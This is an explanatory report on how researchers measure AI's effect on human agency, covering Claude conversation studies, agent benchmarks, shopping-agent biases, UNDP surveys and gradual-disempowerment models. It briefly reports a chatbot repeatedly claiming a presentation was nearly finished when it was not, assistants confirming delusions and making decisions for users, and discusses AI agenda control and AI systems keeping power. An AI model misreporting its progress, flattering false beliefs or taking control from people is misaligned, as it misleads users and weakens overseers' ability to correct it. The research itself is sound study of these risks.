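The researchers could rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. A doctor has this potential over a patient even when the advice is good. For each kind of distortion, the researchers rated a conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe.

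To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading, using a tool called Clio. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated and summarised the rest, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats. In a check, more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

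In a sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, severe potential was rare. The most common severe kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But among the moderate and severe cases that the researchers grouped, handing over actions was the most common kind.

| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Moderate or severe conversations grouped | Conversations with signs that it happened |
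|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions across many areas of life | 13,172 | 0.018% |

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. Software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, had a rate below 1 per cent. An overall average therefore mostly reflects technical work and understates the rate when people ask about their own lives.

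In some of the relationship conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some people who had sent such messages came back and said they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift in what people talked about cannot fully explain the increase. A change in who leaves ratings might explain it. If models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, and personal conversations would then make up more of the rated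 sample.

Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to conversations in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but this is partly circular because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs.

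These ratings could matter for training, since developers often shape an assistant's behaviour with a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will like. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that a standard preference model scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

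A transcript ends before most of the consequences occur. Someone who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it, so the figures for distortions that actually happened are probably too low. A transcript also doesn't show what the person would have done without Claude. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote might otherwise have asked a friend to write one.

Rating conversations one at a time also cannot detect homogenisation. If 10,000 people ask how to reply to a partner and all receive similar advice, each conversation may look harmless even though the replies people send have become more alike.

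### Testing how assistants respond

Assistants are hard to compare using real conversations because users ask each one different things. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 3,000 invented requests, 500 for each of six behaviours they think support human agency.

| Behaviour | What the invented user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
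| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with a conventional benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being given the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

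One language model wrote the requests and another, o3, marked the responses. Each response started with 10 points and lost some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asked for help working out why a measure of fit kept falling, but didn't want a direct explanation. One assistant explained it anyway, and its response lost 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for not suggesting how to continue learning. The deductions came to 18, so it scored 0.

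The test of value manipulation is the most directly relevant to narrowing. An invented user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and faces a decision in which it conflicts with an ordinary benefit, such as money. An assistant scores well if it accepts the user's priority rather than steering them towards the money. If a popular assistant steered everyone towards ordinary benefits, people with unusual values would start to choose like everyone else. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1 per cent, and Meta's scored highest, at 56.2 per cent.

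On leaving important decisions to the user, however, Anthropic's models scored highest, at 59.5 per cent, and xAI's scored lowest, at 17.8 per cent. A low score usually meant that the assistant hesitated but still made a recommendation. An assistant that follows instructions closely tends to respect a user's unusual values, but it also tends to make decisions for users who ask it to. An overall score would therefore depend on the weight given to each behaviour.

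Models from the same company also differed. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8 per cent on deferring decisions, while its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5 per cent. On maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent and Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. Newer models did better at asking clarifying questions, however. The newest in the test, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62 and 81 per cent, while twelve older models scored below 10 per cent. Because scores changed so much between versions, the results are a poor guide to models released since.

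A higher score isn't always better for the user. An experienced user may want an immediate answer rather than a clarifying question, and someone who has thought about a decision for months may want a recommendation. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

People also disagree about which responses support agency. In a separate check, 468 people scored 900 responses. Individuals' agreement with the average of the other people was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI marker, o3, agreed more closely with people's average score, at 0.58.

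### What regular users report

Many people who use chatbots every day believe they have gained control over their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Google funded the research and employs several of the researchers. The main participants recorded videos about three experiences with a chatbot, then gave two-hour interviews in their homes or offices. The interviewers asked about their daily lives, how and why they used AI, what limits they set on their use, and how it had affected them over time. Some friends and relatives also took part, which helped the researchers check what participants said about themselves.

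Participants said AI helped them in five ways: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and handling institutions. Some felt they had more options. A flight attendant in Germany said AI had helped her learn the skills to become a DJ. Charmaine, in Singapore, used it to write emails and prepare for meetings, and credited it with faster promotion, better pay, and more options for the future.

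Fewer participants became better at dealing with institutions. One father had learned enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians were worth their fees. But participants generally didn't feel that AI gave them more influence over government or the labour market, and several felt powerless over how AI would affect society.

Participants who felt they had gained control mostly kept using AI after it made serious mistakes. Rhonda, an American business owner, relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot repeatedly told her that the presentation was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver, and she had to make it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including escaping a religious cult.

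People with unstable lives gained the most. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. By contrast, a teacher in Singapore with many friends and interests used AI mainly for administrative work and noticed little change beyond greater efficiency. Confidence mattered too. Lila, who doubted her own abilities, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed its writing was better than hers, then blamed herself for wasting time.

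Angela's use of a chatbot could be seen as a gain or a risk. During a difficult period, she depended heavily on it and used it for a decision about a relationship. In the Claude conversations, vulnerability and dependence were both associated with greater disempowerment potential. But she may have wanted to leave her partner for years and finally found the support to do it. To decide between these interpretations, a researcher would need to know what she valued and what she could have done before she started using the chatbot.

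Her satisfaction doesn't answer the question, because Claude users also gave high ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs. The recruitment may also have made AI look more helpful than it is for people in general, because the main participants had to be daily users, which excluded people who had tried chatbots and given up. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be short-lived while people lose skills. Participants worried about this too. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

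### When an agent does the shopping

An assistant can influence a purchase even when the person makes the final choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. People chose these books much more often when an AI promoted them in conversation than when they appeared in ordinary search results. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether people would rather keep their book or have a dollar, so a customer satisfaction survey could easily have missed the AI's influence.

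A purchasing agent chooses the product for the user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time. They told agents to choose something that would suit a typical person, and shuffled the products' positions between trials. In the fitness watch trials, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 per cent of the time. Some brands of stapler were never chosen.

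No people shopped in the same experiment, so these figures don't show that agents buy a narrower range than people do. The instructions also left out individual tastes, which encouraged the agents to concentrate their purchases on fewer products. In Matz and colleagues' earlier experiment, an agent chose more distinctive items than people did once it had a summary of their ChatGPT histories. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) concludes that agents' demand may be more uniform than people's, but that researchers have hardly studied the effect on whole markets.

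To measure what influenced the agents, Allouah and colleagues also randomly varied prices, ratings and labels. They then estimated a score *U* for each product, with the chance of choosing product *j* given by

P(j) = e^U(j) ÷ Σ e^U(k), summed over all eight products *k*

If the products are identical, only their positions affect the scores. For Claude, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score and the second column adds 0.557, compared with the bottom right corner. A product in the second column of the top row is therefore e^1.781, or about six, times as likely to be chosen as one in the bottom right corner. The table shows the same calculation for all three models. Without bias, each position would have a 12.5 per cent chance of being chosen.

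| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favoured position | Top row, second column: 27% | Top row, first column: 37% | Top row, third column: 20% |
| Least favoured position | Bottom row, first column: 3% | Bottom row, third column: 4% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |
| A product with a 10% chance, after adding an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
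| The same product, after adding a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

How a shop orders its products determines whether this bias narrows what people buy. If the shop shuffles identical products for each customer, no particular product benefits, and over many purchases the effective number stays at 8. If every customer's agent sees the same order, GPT-4.1's bias reduces the effective number to about 6.1. Putting bestsellers at the top would strengthen the effect by adding the feedback loop found in recommender systems.

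Telling the agents to ignore a product's position made little difference. Position also affected their choices when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses the advantage of the first position as a price difference.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* found in its tests with headphones that coming first was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price with models that responded strongly to price. The figure was 14 per cent with GPT-4o mini and more than 80 per cent with two models that responded little to price.

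Differences between models help preserve variety as long as shoppers use different ones. But an update can change many people's purchases at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the agent switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and sales shifted substantially between products even though nobody's tastes had changed. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues under the same title covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. It again reports that models choose differently and that sales could concentrate on a few sellers.

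Sellers can also tailor their listings to the agents. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description, its share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model doing the shopping. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* found that psychological nudges like those used on human shoppers also substantially changed agents' decisions.

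### Taking the first offer

AI agents could in principle widen people's choices by contacting far more businesses than a person has time for. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market where customers' agents negotiated with agents representing restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, at the lowest price.

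Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Longer lists also led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total benefit (the value of getting what they wanted minus the price) fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. It fell by 44 per cent with GPT-5, though the researchers had set that model to do very little reasoning.

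One likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and market. Even GPT-4.1, which was the least biased when hiring contractors, chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Businesses in such a market could gain more by replying faster than by improving what they sell.

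By contrast, the order of the search results hardly affected the leading models, even though GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had strong preferences about position in the mock shop. There, an agent saw eight products and chose one immediately, while in the market it saw three identical businesses and could ask them questions before buying. Agents may rely less on position when they can gather more information, but neither experiment tested this directly.

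When the researchers gave agents the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. A short list can serve people well if the search that produces it is good. But the simulated customers knew exactly what they wanted, so the measure did not count the benefit of discovering a restaurant they would not have thought to ask for.

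### One decision, three kinds of evidence

Suppose Jill describes her interests to an assistant and asks it to pick an occupation for her. It picks primary teaching, and she applies for a training course. Each method would record a different part of this.

| Evidence | What it could record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coded transcript | Jill handed over a major decision | Whether she became a teacher, and whether teaching fits her values |
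| Model test | How often the assistant decides when someone asks it to | How often real people ask, and whether they follow the advice |
| Interview | Whether Jill feels more in control of her career | Whether she would have chosen engineering without the assistant |

Of transcripts, model tests and interviews, transcripts are best for estimating how often people hand over decisions, though only for the assistant they come from. Model tests allow fairer comparisons between assistants because every model gets the same requests. Interviews can cover months of a person's life, but they depend on the person's memory and their own explanation of causes.

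The methods can also produce opposite results for the same assistant. If the assistant had refused to choose and asked Jill about her values, it would have scored well for deferring important decisions, and a coder would have seen less risk in the transcript. Jill might still have felt that she had received no help.

None of these methods would show whether the assistant recommends primary teaching to nearly everyone. The shopping experiments come closer, because the researchers knew all the options and recorded many choices from the same set. But the agents in those experiments shopped for imaginary customers, who could not reject a purchase, change their instructions or decide to shop for themselves.

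## Can agency be tracked across a whole society?

Transcripts, interviews and simulated shops show what happens with particular assistants and tasks. To find out whether a whole population is losing control over its choices, researchers can ask a representative sample the same question every few years. They can also examine how much AI systems influence decisions that people make together, such as votes on a council or a company board.

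### Asking people how much control they have

The World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since 1981, asks "how much freedom of choice and control" they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. People answer on a scale from 1 (no choice at all) to 10 (a great deal of choice).

The question is short enough to fit into any national survey, but it combines having options with controlling results. Jill, the graduate in Foster's example, might be free to apply for hundreds of jobs and still feel that screening software determines the results. If she answers 5, we can't tell whether she lacks options or control.

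The Relative Autonomy Index is based on why people do what they do. It comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. Sabina Alkire, an economist who works on the capability approach, and other researchers have used it to study women's autonomy in poorer countries. In a common version, people consider one area of life at a time and rate three reasons for what they do in it, from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true). For Jill's job, the reasons would be:

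- pressure (*p*): someone would punish her if she didn't teach, or reward her if she did
- approval (*a*): she wants other people to think well of her
- her own values (*v*): she personally believes that teaching is the right thing to do

The score runs from −9 to 9:

RAI = 3*v* − *a* − 2*p*

If Jill rates pressure 1, approval 2 and her own values 4, she scores 8. A classmate whose family pushed her into teaching might rate them 4, 3 and 2, and score −5, but employment statistics would record both as teachers.

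The index needs some adapting for AI, because nobody punishes people for ignoring a chatbot. Someone who took the first occupation an assistant suggested, to save effort, might rate all three reasons 1 and score 0, the same as someone who rated all three 4. Researchers could add a fourth reason, such as "an assistant suggested it and I didn't look any further". Even then, Jill's score would rise if an assistant had talked her into valuing teaching.

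### What the United Nations survey found

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025: A Matter of Choice* defines freedom by the options available to people and treats their choices as expressions of their agency. It doesn't count every decision handed to a machine as a loss. Few people want to work out the chance of rain from raw weather data, and a forecast helps a farmer decide what to do about the crops. A weapon that decides by itself who is a combatant is at the other extreme. People who don't know whether carrying a backpack or going out at night will count against them lose some freedom even in ordinary activities.

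For the report, pollsters interviewed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the survey's methodology note, they reached most people by telephone, but used web questionnaires in Germany and the United States. They asked a question about control that closely follows the World Values Survey. They then asked how much freedom of choice and control people think they will have in five years, "as digital technologies, including artificial intelligence, become more integrated into daily life".

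UNDP counted answers from 8 to 10 as high control. In countries with very high human development, about 45 per cent of people reported high control now, but only 32.1 per cent expected it in five years. The share stayed at about 45 per cent in countries with low or medium human development, and at about 57 per cent in those with high human development.

A fall of about 13 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error. But it may reflect only a small change in how people feel, because only answers of 8 or more count as high control. If 13 per cent of people answered 8 for today and 7 for the future, and everyone else gave the same answer twice, the share with high control would fall by 13 points, while the average answer would fall by only 0.13. Larger falls below the cut-off, such as from 7 to 1, wouldn't change the share.

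UNDP suggests that people in the richest countries may expect less control because they have had more exposure to AI, but says the causes are unclear. Age could be part of the explanation. UNDP found that older people expected to lose more control than younger people did, and attributes the expected losses to AI. But a 75-year-old may expect to have less control at 80 because of their health, and countries with very high human development tend to have older populations. The survey could have separated these explanations by leaving out the reference to technology for a randomly chosen half of the sample.

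Answers to the second question are forecasts. To find out whether people lose control, pollsters would have to repeat the first question in later years. With about 1,000 people per country, the share reporting high control would have to differ by more than about 4 percentage points between two surveys for pollsters to be confident that it had changed.

A question about personal control would also miss a fall in the range of options people exercise across a society, because each person could still feel fully in control. UNDP reproduces a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with those of people in 65 countries who took part in the World Values Survey. ChatGPT's answers were closest to those from countries with very high human development and furthest from those from countries with low human development. UNDP warns that cultures could become more alike as more people gain access to such models.

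### What the Human Development Index records

UNDP is best known for the Human Development Index, which it has published since 1990. The index combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person. UNDP converts each of these to a score between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A country with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has an index of about 0.80.

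The *Human Development Report* describes development in terms of choices, but its Human Development Index mostly records functionings, the things people have achieved, such as a long life and a finished education. These achievements also make other things possible, and income comes closest to measuring options because people can spend it in many ways. But the index doesn't show what else people could have done. If an official, or an AI adviser that everyone obeyed, sent every graduate into the same occupation without affecting health, schooling or income, the index would not change.

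This makes the index a poor warning of the narrowing that AI might cause. Citizens could be healthy, educated and well paid in an economy where software made most of the decisions. Adding a survey question about control would help only if people's answers followed changes in their real options.

### Getting used to fewer options

People's wishes can shrink to fit what is available, as Bob's did in Costella's example when the medical schools closed. Philosophers call such wishes *adaptive preferences*. A person who no longer wants the missing options may not feel any lack of control, so surveys may not detect the loss.

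Sen has often cited a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Hardly any of the widows did, although they were a particularly deprived group. If people can get used to poor health, they can presumably get used to having few occupations or newspapers to choose from.

The UNDP figures are consistent with adaptation. People in the richest countries generally have more schooling and money than people in countries with low or medium human development, but they were no more likely to report high control. They may judge their lives by a higher standard. But the figures would look the same if wealth did little for people's sense of control, or if people in different cultures used the scale differently.

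Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, suggests in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that losing agency to AI "could feel like a convenience, a relief". Someone who no longer has to compare 40 insurance policies may report more control, and may be right. But someone whose assistant has stopped mentioning most of the policies without saying so could also report more control.

One reply to this problem is that researchers should not be too quick to overrule people. The philosopher Serene Khader has argued that many people who seem to have adapted are making the best of bad options and still want better ones. A woman who says that engineering "isn't for me" may mean that no firm in her town would hire her. Asking what she would do if firms did hire women could reveal this.

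Researchers can also follow the same people over time. Adaptation takes a while, so a sudden loss of options should show up as a dip before people get used to it. This works for the closure of a medical school, but less well for a recommender that drops a few items each month, because people may adapt as fast as their options shrink.

Survey researchers can also use *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of invented people whom everyone rates on the same scale. Suppose Jill and a woman in another country both rate their own freedom of choice at 7, then rate a fictional graduate who can choose between two jobs. If Jill gives the graduate a 3 and the other woman gives the graduate an 8, their own 7s aren't equivalent, because Jill feels she has more choice than the graduate and the other woman feels she has less. Vignettes correct for differences in how people use the scale, but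 not for the possibility that people don't know about some options.

The most direct check is to compare people's answers with evidence about their options, such as which jobs they could get or which search results they saw. If the options shrink while reported control stays high, adaptation is a plausible explanation, though people may not have cared about the options they lost. Without this evidence, a steady average of 7 would not show whether people's options had changed.

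### Losing influence together

People can also lose control of decisions that none of them makes alone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without any AI system trying to seize power.

Their argument begins with two reasons these systems serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people in order to function. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for their own benefit, and because the customer earns money by working too. Governments likewise need citizens who pay taxes. If AI replaces most human work, this dependence disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

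Firms that insisted on human decisions might lose to faster competitors, so even those that disliked the trend would feel pressure to follow it. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to protect human jobs.

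They distinguish two outcomes. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live comfortably on investments or a basic income while having less and less say over what the economy produces. Most familiar statistics would detect the first outcome but could miss the second, because national income would be growing and health might be improving.

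The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every role, and on people failing to coordinate in response. It also covers two changes that are easily confused: power passing from many people to a few, and power passing from people to AI systems. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century. If that share fell sharply, workers would lose influence, but the money might go to other people, such as shareholders, so the figure alone couldn't show which change had happened.

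### Counting decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to make the second kind of change measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

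In a committee of three people who decide by majority vote, any two can settle a matter, so there are three minimal decisive coalitions, all human. If the committee gives votes to two AI systems, a majority becomes three out of five, and two people who agree can no longer settle a matter without a third vote. There are now ten minimal decisive coalitions. Six contain two people and one AI system, three contain one person and both AI systems, and only one is all human.

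How much influence the people have lost depends on whether the AI systems vote independently. If both run on the same model, they may always vote alike, and then they act as one member with two votes. The table assumes that each person and each AI system is equally likely to vote either way. In the last column, the two AI systems vote as a pair, which is also equally likely to vote either way.

| | Three people | With two independent AI voters | With two AI voters that always agree |
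|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal decisive coalitions | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| All-human coalitions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Share that are all human | 100% | 10% | 25% |
| Chance that a given person's vote decides the result | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |

In the last column, the AI systems win seven times out of eight, losing only when all three people oppose them. Yet all-human coalitions make up a larger share of the total than in the middle column. Someone tracking only that share would wrongly conclude that people gained influence when the two systems started to agree. The hiring models' correlated judgments suggest that agreement between AI voters is a realistic concern.

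### Three ways to lose a vote

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose collective agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power, as they did on the committee. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle, because people may never learn which options an AI system left out. But a system can control the result even if it leaves nothing out. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing what to build on an empty site.

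| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Library | Park | Housing |
| Ben | Park | Housing | Library |
| Chloe | Housing | Library | Park |

Two of the three voters prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to housing, and two prefer housing to the library. An AI system schedules a vote between two of the proposals, then a vote between the winner and the third. If everyone votes for what they prefer, the proposal held back until the second round always wins. For example, if the system holds back the library, the park beats housing and then loses to the library.

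The AI scheduler has no vote, and any two people can still settle each ballot. Counting coalitions from the voting rules would therefore show no change, even though the scheduler decides what gets built. To detect its influence, an auditor would have to examine how the options and their order were chosen, perhaps by having people prepare a second agenda for some decisions and comparing the results.

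The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest measuring how far a society is from that point. This end state makes sense as a warning about AI only if we know who is in the coalition. A human dictator would also be a single minimal coalition, and so would the whole membership of a club that decided everything unanimously, where every person has a veto.

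Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from such a state if AI systems were in control. The systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making. A hospital could do this by running its appointments without AI for a day. They also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure.

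The metrics suit bodies with written rules, such as boards, courts and parliaments. They are harder to apply to the economy and culture, which worry Kulveit and colleagues at least as much. Nobody votes on which songs become popular or which skills employers stop paying for, so there is no obvious list of coalitions to count.

### Which groups gain power over others

A different proposal, *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025), would compare how power is distributed among four broad groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It defines power as a relation between two parties in which what one wants affects what the other does, and would describe each relation in six ways.

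Suppose a technology company wants a university laboratory to study language models.

| Dimension | In this example |
|---|---|
| Bases | The company's money and computing power |
| Means | It offers a research grant |
| Scope | What the laboratory studies |
| Degree | The chance of studying language models rises from 20% to 70% |
| Cost to the company | The price of the grant |
| Cost to the laboratory | The other research it gives up by accepting |

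Four groups have 12 such relations, since each group can have power over the other three. Assessing six dimensions of each relation would require 72 assessments, and more if the technology sector were divided into large companies and start-ups. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues leave the choice of indicators to a panel of experts from all four groups. The panel would use a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity matters because some members would have power over others.

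They warn against reducing power to one number, because its dimensions may not be comparable. Their early assessment, that the technology sector is gaining power over other sectors, relies mainly on trends in resources, such as cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of powerful models. But by their definition resources are only the bases of power, and cheap hardware and widely available models could strengthen universities and campaigners too. The conclusion may well be right, but it needs evidence about the other dimensions, especially how much one group changes what another does.

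The index could help with the question that the labour share leaves open. If power were moving to a few companies, their assessments should rise as those of other groups fell. The index would not show whether people as a whole were losing influence to AI systems, because all four of its groups consist of people.

The website *Tracking AI Influence* is a dashboard of indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, designed with gradual disempowerment in mind. It covers areas where AI systems may take over human roles, such as work, creativity, government and companionship.

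### Using AI is not the same as losing control

Measures of AI use are the easiest to collect, but it isn't clear how they relate to power. The forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposals don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, many people would see that as a benefit, and programmers might be building more of what they wanted. UNDP's weather forecast example also supports this point.

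One suggestion in the post is to supplement the data with interviews of the people it covers, or to ask them directly whether they feel disempowered. That would help interpret a rise in AI use, but adaptation could distort their answers, as it could in the surveys.

Another suggestion is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who enters prompts and picks the best of what comes out. A reply to the post compares this with a piano, which lets people compose music they could never work out with their voices alone. Software that edits sound waves directly can produce any sound, but it doesn't empower a musician in the same way. Researchers could measure this by asking people to describe what they want before they use a tool, then having others judge how closely the result matches.

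Prediction alone is not enough, however. Jill might predict with complete accuracy that a hiring system will reject her and still have no influence over it.

The post also suggests checking whether people who oversee AI are just "rubber-stamping" its decisions. This would make up for a weakness in one of the trends Boudreaux wants to track, how often people override an AI system's recommendations. If an overseer reviews 1,000 recommendations a month and overrides only the faulty ones, the number of overrides will fall as the AI makes fewer mistakes, even if the overseer is just as careful as before.

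| | At first | The AI improves | The overseer stops checking carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Overrides | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Override rate | 4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Share of faults caught | 80% | 80% | 16% |

The override rate falls by the same amount in both cases, but the overseer has lost control only in the last column. An organisation normally can't calculate the bottom row, because it doesn't know about the faults the overseer missed. If it secretly adds 50 recommendations that the overseer should reject, it can count how many the overseer catches. An attentive overseer would catch about 40 and an inattentive one about 8, so even a small test would distinguish them.

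The planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult because testers can only plant mistakes they have thought of. According to another reply to the post, such tests also miss the reasons oversight fails after someone has noticed a problem. Staff may stay silent for fear of legal liability, or an institution may respond too slowly. A fuller test would follow each planted error past the overseer and record whether anyone stopped the decision in time.

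## When is a narrower range of choices a loss?

Two people could agree on how far a population's choices had narrowed and still disagree about whether it mattered. One might say that the population is happier with what it now chooses, the other that it has stopped finding out what else it might like, and both could be right.

### Converging on something better

People sometimes become more alike because they have learned something. In 2016 a computer program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the public could soon use programs stronger than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used one of them, KataGo, to grade human experts' moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had improved little for 66 years, then rose sharply. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*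 (2022) found that professionals began to imitate the moves AI programs preferred, especially in the first 50 moves of a game, and that their average move reduced their chance of winning by less than before.

Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position. This is compatible with convergence, since a move unknown in 2015 can be the one most players choose by 2018. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research that links AI both to better and more novel moves and to convergence on fewer patterns. They also analysed professional games since 1980 and found that players increasingly left several parts of the board unsettled at once, as strong programs do.

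The change that Cerioli and colleagues measured began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, so AI can't be the whole explanation. According to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), the diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before superhuman programs arrived, as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones.

Go is also an unusually easy case to judge, because every player wants to win and a better move is better for anyone who plays it. Choices of restaurant or career have no such common standard. If everyone in Jill's year became a primary teacher, we could not conclude that teaching was best for each of them.

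People may also narrow their choices on purpose. Someone who lets an assistant pick the week's groceries has chosen to spend the time on something else, and can go back to picking them. Some people want fewer options even when choosing takes no time. Willy, who keeps going to the pub when he means to work, might want the pub removed from his options. In a laboratory experiment by Toussaert (2018), more than a quarter of participants preferred to remove tempting options from the set they would choose from.

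### Can there be too many options?

If large menus make people worse off, a system that shortens them helps people. The best-known evidence for this effect, called *choice overload*, comes from Iyengar and Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams. Of the customers who stopped at the small display, 30 per cent bought a jam, compared with 3 per cent at the large one. In another experiment, people who chose from 6 chocolates rated their choice 6.3 out of 7, while those who chose from 30 rated theirs 5.5.

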